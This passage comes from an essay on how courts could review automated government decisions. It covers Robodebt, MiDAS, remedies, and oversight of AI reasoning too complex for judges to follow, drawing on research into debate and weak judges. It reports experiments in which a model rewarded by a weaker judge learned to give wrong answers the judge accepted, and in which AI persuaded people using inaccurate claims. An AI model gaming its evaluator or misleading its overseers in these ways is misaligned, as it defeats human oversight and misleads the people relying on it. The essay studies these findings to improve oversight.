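|---|---|---|
| First harm | July 2015 | October 2013 |
| Practice stopped | November 2019, after 4 years 4 months | August 2015, after 1 year 10 months |
| Refunds | From July 2020, after 5 years | By August 2017, after 3 years 10 months |
| Court approval of the last compensation | June 2026, after 10 years 11 months | January 2024, after 10 years 3 months |

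Both governments abandoned the practice while people were suing them, before any court had ruled on the system as a whole. The lawsuits seem to have been effective in forcing officials to take legal advice or look at their own figures, but slow to produce results after that.

No judge needed to understand sophisticated software in either case. Robodebt failed because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and MiDAS failed because the state punished people who had not had a fair chance to answer. A machine-learning model with the same error rate might have lasted longer, because nobody could have identified one false assumption and shown that it affected everyone.

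### Which remedy reaches everyone

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Quashing one decision | The agency must decide this claimant's case again | Everyone else's decision stands, and so does the system |
| Striking down the policy | The agency must stop or change the system | Past decisions may stand until someone challenges them |
| Ordering disclosure | Other people can find out whether they have a claim | Nobody gets any money |
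| Reopening past cases | The agency finds and corrects errors itself | Harm that a corrected decision can't undo |
| Damages | Compensation for lost homes, health or credit | The system, if the agency prefers to keep paying |

The standard remedy in England, quashing a single decision, is the least useful one when the same error is repeated across thousands of cases. The Australian department could have kept dropping individual debts indefinitely, since most people who received a demand never sued.

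Striking down the policy does more, but American federal judges now have less room to protect people who are not parties to the case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that they probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone a policy affects. It left class actions available, and it did not decide whether a court that sets aside an agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act does so for everyone. Claimants who want to stop an automated system should therefore consider suing as a class from the start, or through associations with many members, as some plaintiffs did in the case where the court ordered the humanities grants restored.

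Robodebt suggests that disclosure can be more valuable than any other remedy, even though it looks minor. The same class action was worth far more after the Royal Commission published what officials knew. If a court had obtained the 2014 legal advice in 2017, it might have prevented several years of debt demands.

Damages are the hardest remedy to get. English law gives no general right to compensation for an unlawful public decision. A claimant must also prove something such as negligence, misfeasance or a breach of human rights, and misfeasance depends on officials' state of mind. An agency that deliberately avoided asking whether its system was lawful might escape liability for misfeasance if the claimant couldn't prove that it suspected the system was unlawful. Michigan avoids much of this problem by making the state itself pay for a breach of due process.

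### Whether courts should worry about chaos

English courts have discretion over whether to grant a remedy. If a court finds that software decided one case unlawfully, thousands of similar decisions may be open to challenge, and the agency will argue that reopening them would stop it from doing its other work. This argument has some merit, because staff who spend a year on old files can't process new claims, and other people who need benefits may have to wait longer. Many of the old decisions were also correct, and people have arranged their lives around them.

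In a 1967 case about the reorganisation of schools in Enfield, Lord Denning gave the classic reply to the argument that correcting an unlawful decision would be too disruptive: "Even if chaos should result, still the law must be obeyed." If the size of a mistake could excuse it, a government could more easily avoid correcting an error that affected 100,000 people than one that affected ten.

Sales notes that judges have been more willing to talk about granting disruptive remedies than to grant them. He finds it hard to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy while expecting chaos, but he identifies several in which the likely disruption was an additional reason for refusing one. He would like courts to devise orders that do justice between the parties without forcing an agency to scrap an expensive and generally effective system, and that give it time to fix the system. Since 2022,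 English judges have had express statutory power to suspend an order quashing a decision or to limit its retrospective effect.

That power is reasonable for a system that pays people, because shutting the system down overnight could leave them without money. It would be much harder to defend for a system that takes money from people, because a government can stop collecting debts it can't prove without causing chaos, as Australia and Michigan did.

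Reopening past decisions is a bigger task, but software also makes it easier. The agency usually has a list of everyone the program dealt with, which it would not have if hundreds of officials had each made the mistake in their own way. If rechecking a case took an hour, Michigan's 53,633 files would have occupied about 32 people for a year, which a state government can manage. Where rechecking is impractical, the agency can do as Australia did and refund everyone affected, accepting that some of them did owe something. Examining each case closely can keep people waiting for years, as it did many parents in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, even if it may sound fairer.

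Before choosing between these options, a court could measure the error rate by suspending its order for two months and telling the agency to recheck a random sample. If the state had rechecked 500 of the 22,427 findings that MiDAS made on its own, it would have learned that between about 91% and 95% of them all were wrong. Two reviewers could have finished in time at an hour a case. An error rate that high would justify cancelling every finding at once and making the agency prove any it wanted to keep. If the sample had shown an error rate of 2%, the court might reasonably have ordered the agency to write to everyone affected and offer a review.

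## Reviewing reasoning too complex for a judge to follow

Any judge could understand what was wrong with Robodebt and MiDAS, but judges may not be able to spot the mistakes of a system that reasons better than they do. Suppose a drugs regulator lets an AI system decide licence applications, and the system refuses to license a new drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The regulator withholds nothing from the manufacturer, handing over the trial data, a working copy of the system and the system's 10,000-step justification. Each step is in plain English, but nobody can keep enough of them in mind to judge the argument as a whole.

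Disclosure, or rerunning the decision with altered facts, may expose reasoning that was hidden. But if the reasoning is already complete and honest and the judge still cannot follow it, further disclosure will not help.

### Danaher's worry about rule by algorithm

The legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. *The Threat of Algocracy* separates the privacy worry that governments and companies collect people's data covertly from the worry that the reasoning behind decisions may be beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks the second worry is at least as serious and has had less attention.

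Danaher builds on the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund argues that being better at finding the right answer is not enough to justify making the decisions, because people should be able to understand the reasons for rules that others force on them. Danaher applies this to software and says that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. He concludes that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy even when the results are good, because it reduces both participation and understanding.

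Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public administration could end up in the same position after a series of sensible purchases. He also thinks a rough description isn't enough, such as telling taxpayers that a program picks out likely evaders. If citizens are equals, he argues, they must be able to examine the factors the program uses, though not every detail.

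One reply is that courts already rely on science that judges couldn't reproduce. A judge who accepts a DNA match has not run the laboratory test and probably couldn't derive the statistics. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested a method, how often it goes wrong and whether scientists in the field accept it. A judge could ask the same about the drug regulator's system. Danaher accepts that people constantly defer to experts, but considers this a compromise that society should overcome if it can. He adds that data-mining may widen the gap between those who control the systems and everyone else.

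The comparison with DNA works well for error rates, which a court can examine without understanding the method. It works less well for a party's ability to challenge a result. If a laboratory contaminates a sample, a rival expert can explain to the judge what happened and why it matters, because people understand each part of the process. The manufacturer may have no such expert. It can be told that the system is usually right, but it has little to say in answer. Danaher is concerned about losing this ability to respond.

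### Checking 200 steps out of 10,000

The court might appoint an expert to check part of the justification. Suppose ten of the 10,000 steps are wrong, and any one of these mistakes is serious enough to undermine the refusal. The expert checks 200 steps at random. Her sample has a 98% chance of missing any given mistake, so the chance that it misses all ten is about 0.98^10, or 82%, which leaves her an 18% chance of finding anything wrong. For a 95% chance, she would have to check about 2,600 steps. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 430 hours.

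This calculation assumes that she chooses steps at random without repeating any, recognises a bad step whenever she sees one, and can judge each step without reading the others. It also assumes there are ten mistakes to find. Less favourable assumptions make the task much harder.

| Assumption | Chance that 200 checks find a mistake | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bad steps, and she recognises every one she sees | 18% | About 2,600 |
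| Ten bad steps, and she has an even chance of recognising each one she sees | 10% | About 5,200 |
| One bad step, and she recognises it if she sees it | 2% | 9,500 |

Some mistakes are conflicts between steps that could each be reasonable alone. Step 41 might assume that patients have healthy kidneys, while step 7,306 relies on a study of patients whose kidneys were failing. A random sample of 200 steps would have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including both, and the expert would still have to notice the conflict.

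If she finds nothing wrong in 200 steps, she can be fairly confident that fewer than about 150 of the 10,000 are bad. That would be reassuring if the court wanted to know the error rate, as it would when rechecking a sample of fraud findings like MiDAS's. It is much less reassuring for a chain of reasoning, because one bad step may be enough to defeat the conclusion.

### When checking is easier than finding

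Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a program check their proofs. In January 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They produced a proof in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can check every step against fixed rules of logic. Anyone who trusts that program can accept the proof without knowing how the systems found it. Nobody would need to choose a sample of steps to review, even if a proof had 10,000 of them.

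People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, which is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Erdős had worded this problem loosely, so mathematicians had to decide what a worthwhile answer would prove.

Some public decisions can be checked even if a judge can't follow the computer's reasoning. A computer may take hours to find a good way of assigning thousands of teachers to schools, but a clerk with a list can confirm that no school has too many. A claimant can redo the sum that reduced her benefit. If somebody writes the income rules as exact statements, a computer can also check that the benefits software follows them.

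The drug refusal lacks this property, partly because its facts are in dispute. Two trials may give conflicting results on whether the drug helped patients walk further, and it may be unclear whether patients dropped out because of side effects. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from the trial data, but not whether a nurse recorded the data correctly.

The statute may also be vague, for example if it requires the regulator to license a drug when its "benefits outweigh its risks". Sales argues in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2019) that open-textured ideas such as fairness let people applying the law consider things that the rules do not list, and that computer code excludes these considerations. He traces the point to Aristotle, who thought that because legislators can't foresee every case, whoever applies a law must be able to adjust it to serve its purpose.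 Sales expected that machines might one day do this, or at least recognise hard cases and pass them to a person. In 2025 he still thought AI was poorly suited to evaluative judgments, such as whether someone is "of good character" or a "danger to the community".

Finally, people disagree about how to weigh benefits against harms. Suppose the drug would give 500 patients an extra year of walking each but kill one of them. If the system treats a death as equal to 600 lost years of walking, it will refuse the licence. If it uses 400, it will grant the licence. Patients who are losing the use of their legs may prefer the lower figure and a cautious regulator the higher one, and nobody can prove which is correct.

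A proof could still help by separating the calculation from the choice. If a computer confirmed that the refusal followed from the trial results and the figure of 600, the judge could skip the calculation and ask whether the statute allowed the regulator to use that figure and whether anyone had consulted patients about it. A court could reasonably expect a regulator to set out its assumptions in this way. But real justifications contain many such choices, and some may be hard to recognise as choices.

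### Helping a weaker judge with debate

An opponent can make a long argument easier to check by pointing to its weakest step. If the manufacturer's AI found the conflict between steps 41 and 7,306, the judge would have to examine two steps instead of thousands. In a version of this idea called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

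In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they had not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between AI systems that could read and quote the story, compared with 60% without help. But these participants lacked information that a debater could supply by quoting the right passage. Later experiments in which debaters had no unseen text to quote gave less consistent results. Debate may therefore be better at showing judges evidence they have not seen than at making difficult reasoning understandable.

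The newest experiment is closer to the drug case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, and each had three turns of about 100 words. The researchers also tested weaker AI systems as judges.

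| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped the people, although 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. They started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could have been due to chance, but Gemma's was too large for that.

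People did not improve when they could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. They went from 51.3% correct to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. If only the regulator can afford a capable AI, the hearing will resemble this setup more than the debate. People's confidence after reading a debate was a useful signal, however. Of those who rated it at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. A judge who remains unsure after hearing both sides therefore has some reason to distrust her answer.

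A critic also has to be skilled enough to help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming and logic problems, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged it. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only from the solver, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right from wrong, and debate made no difference. The judges in those two pairings also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds brought no measurable improvement.

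Argument can also be cooperative. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative method, while stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse. Courts could try something similar with experts. In 2024 Sales suggested that judges could direct the parties towards an agreed statement of how a system works. The judge would then have fewer disputes to settle, but would probably not notice an error that both sides had missed.

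### Training a system to persuade

Most of these experiments used systems that had not been trained to persuade the judge they faced, and such training can change the result. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a Google model whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer to a mathematics problem. The model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. When they also trained it as a critic of its own answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. At its peak, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

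The critic also needed a length limit. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. Courts face the same tradeoff when they limit the length of written submissions.

People also respond to the quantity of information in an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in online conversations about British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In a later study, the debaters did not close the gap even with a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten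 them. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel their conversation partner had made things up.

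The participants were volunteers in an online survey who talked to one persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A judge hears both sides, has more time and must write reasons that an appeal court can read. She is probably harder to mislead, but the study gives no estimate of how much harder. It suggests that a judge should not find a 10,000-step justification more convincing merely because it answers every objection at length. She would do better to require each side to identify the few claims its case depends on, then have someone check them.

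### Reviewing power, procedure and results

A court could review the refused drug licence without assessing the science, so nobody would have to understand all 10,000 steps. The court would ask whether the statute let the regulator automate the decision, whether the manufacturer had a fair chance to answer the evidence, and how well the system's decisions usually turn out. Judges already review many ordinary technical decisions in much this way.

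A wrong refusal is hard to detect. If the regulator licenses a harmful drug, patients become ill and doctors can report it, but if it refuses a good one, nobody in the country takes it, and the people it would have helped never find out. A system could therefore become steadily more cautious while its safety record improved. The regulator could test the system on old applications for drugs that other countries went on to license, though this would reveal less about how it handles new kinds of treatment.

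Even an excellent record does not resolve the manufacturer's complaint, because if the system is right in 97 cases out of 100, the court cannot tell from that whether this refusal is one of the three errors.

### Asking experts or an algorithm commission

The court could instead send the justification to a panel of pharmacologists and computer scientists. In his 2019 lecture, Sales proposed a permanent body for such work, an "algorithm commission" staffed by coding experts and assisted by lawyers and ethicists. It would see commercially secret code in confidence, invite public comments and publish as much of its findings as it could. It would examine systems before agencies used them and again once results were available.

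A court could ask the commission for a neutral report on a system, which would avoid the expense of cross-examining rival experts over several days. The commission could also ask a court for guidance on human rights. Sales compared it to a constitutional court because it would enforce basic principles on all public software. In his later lectures, he suggested that judges could refer cases about system-wide faults to it. He warned that the commission would not be cheap, but thought the cost proportionate to the risks.

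In the drug case, the commission could measure the system's error rate and spend the 430 hours on a spot check. It would also have the advantage of being independent of the regulator. But if no person can understand the argument, the commission's members could only test the system. Where they did understand more than the judge, she would probably have to take their word for it. Sales acknowledges the danger of "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite" and thinks openness would reduce it. Danaher is less hopeful, arguing that courts reviewing algorithms would depend on experts to explain them and would rarely have the confidence to disagree, so rule by algorithm would become rule by experts.

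### Giving the court its own AI

A court's own AI could read the whole justification overnight and list the five steps most likely to be wrong, which human experts would then check. This is a sensible division of labour because people can't search the whole justification for errors but can sometimes check individual steps. It also fits what Elasky and colleagues found, provided the court's system is better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checks its claims.

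But the judge can check only the mistakes that the reviewing system reports. If it finds none, she has to rely on one system she can't follow to approve another. The two may also miss the same mistakes, especially if the same company made both or they were trained on the same data. Carro and colleagues found a related weakness when three copies of one model discussed a debate. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone dissenters corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, so a court would be wise to use systems from several developers.

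Danaher doubts that everyone could have a personal AI to help them understand the algorithms that govern them, partly because of what happened in chess. When people and computers played as teams, strong human players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If the same were true of judges, they would do best to repeat whatever their AI recommended. The manufacturer would then have lost its human judge without agreeing to it, although Sir Geoffrey Vos made such agreement a condition of machine judging.

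### Forbidding decisions that no human can justify

The law could bar the regulator from refusing a licence unless a person can defend the refusal in terms that others can check. French and EU law already restrict some systems whose results officials can't explain. Sales has suggested a presumption against unexplained decisions, which would have much the same effect through the courts.

The regulator could still use its system to look for danger. If the system detected a pattern of liver damage in the trial data, staff could examine the patients' test results and refuse the licence if those results showed damage. If staff found no reason they could understand, they would have to base their decision on the ordinary evidence. Either way, the manufacturer would be able to respond to the regulator's reasons.

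The rule could harm patients. Suppose that out of every 1,000 applications, human experts mistakenly license 20 dangerous drugs and the system only 5. The rule would then put 15 more dangerous drugs on the market, and knowing that the regulator had acted for comprehensible reasons would not help the people they harmed. Danaher himself does not favour simply resisting such systems, because they can produce better results and may sometimes be less biased than people. The rule would also tempt staff to accept the system's conclusion on trust and then find a respectable reason for it, which would bring back the problem of unfaithful explanations.

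A ban on reasoning that judges can't follow is easier to defend for imprisonment than for drug approval. A prisoner has a strong claim to reasons he can dispute, and holding him for a reason nobody understands wrongs him even if the prediction is right. A company seeking to sell a drug has a weaker claim to such reasons, and other people's lives depend on the decision.

### Overruling a system that is usually right

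Whichever approach a court takes, it will sometimes overturn a decision that was correct. Suppose the system decides 1,000 applications and gets 970 right. A judge reviews every one and, after hearing both sides, picks the right answer 80% of the time, much more often than the people in the debate experiment did. If she substituted her own view whenever she disagreed, she would correct 24 of the 30 mistakes but reverse 194 correct decisions. The number of wrong decisions would rise from 30 to 200, and only 11% of her reversals would be justified.

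On judicial review, a judge would usually send an application for a drug licence back to the regulator instead of granting the licence, so the result would often be delay. If the drug is dangerous, delay harms only the manufacturer. If the automated system had correctly approved a good drug and a competitor persuaded the judge to quash the licence, patients would go without the drug while the regulator decided again.

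She could do much better by intervening only when someone identified a particular mistake that she or an expert could confirm. Suppose she overturned 12 decisions, 10 of which were wrong. If the regulator corrected those 10 but mistakenly changed the other two, 22 wrong decisions would remain instead of 30. A selective judge can therefore improve the system's results even if her knowledge is far more limited than the system's. But she would leave 20 mistakes in place because nobody could demonstrate them, and the manufacturer of a good drug might lose its case as a result.

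As with the fraud tool, an overall accuracy figure should not settle the matter. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 applications were for drugs that treat rare diseases, and 20 of the 30 mistakes were among them. The system would be 97% accurate overall but wrong about a third of the rare-disease drugs. A manufacturer of one of those drugs could point this out without following any of the system's reasoning.
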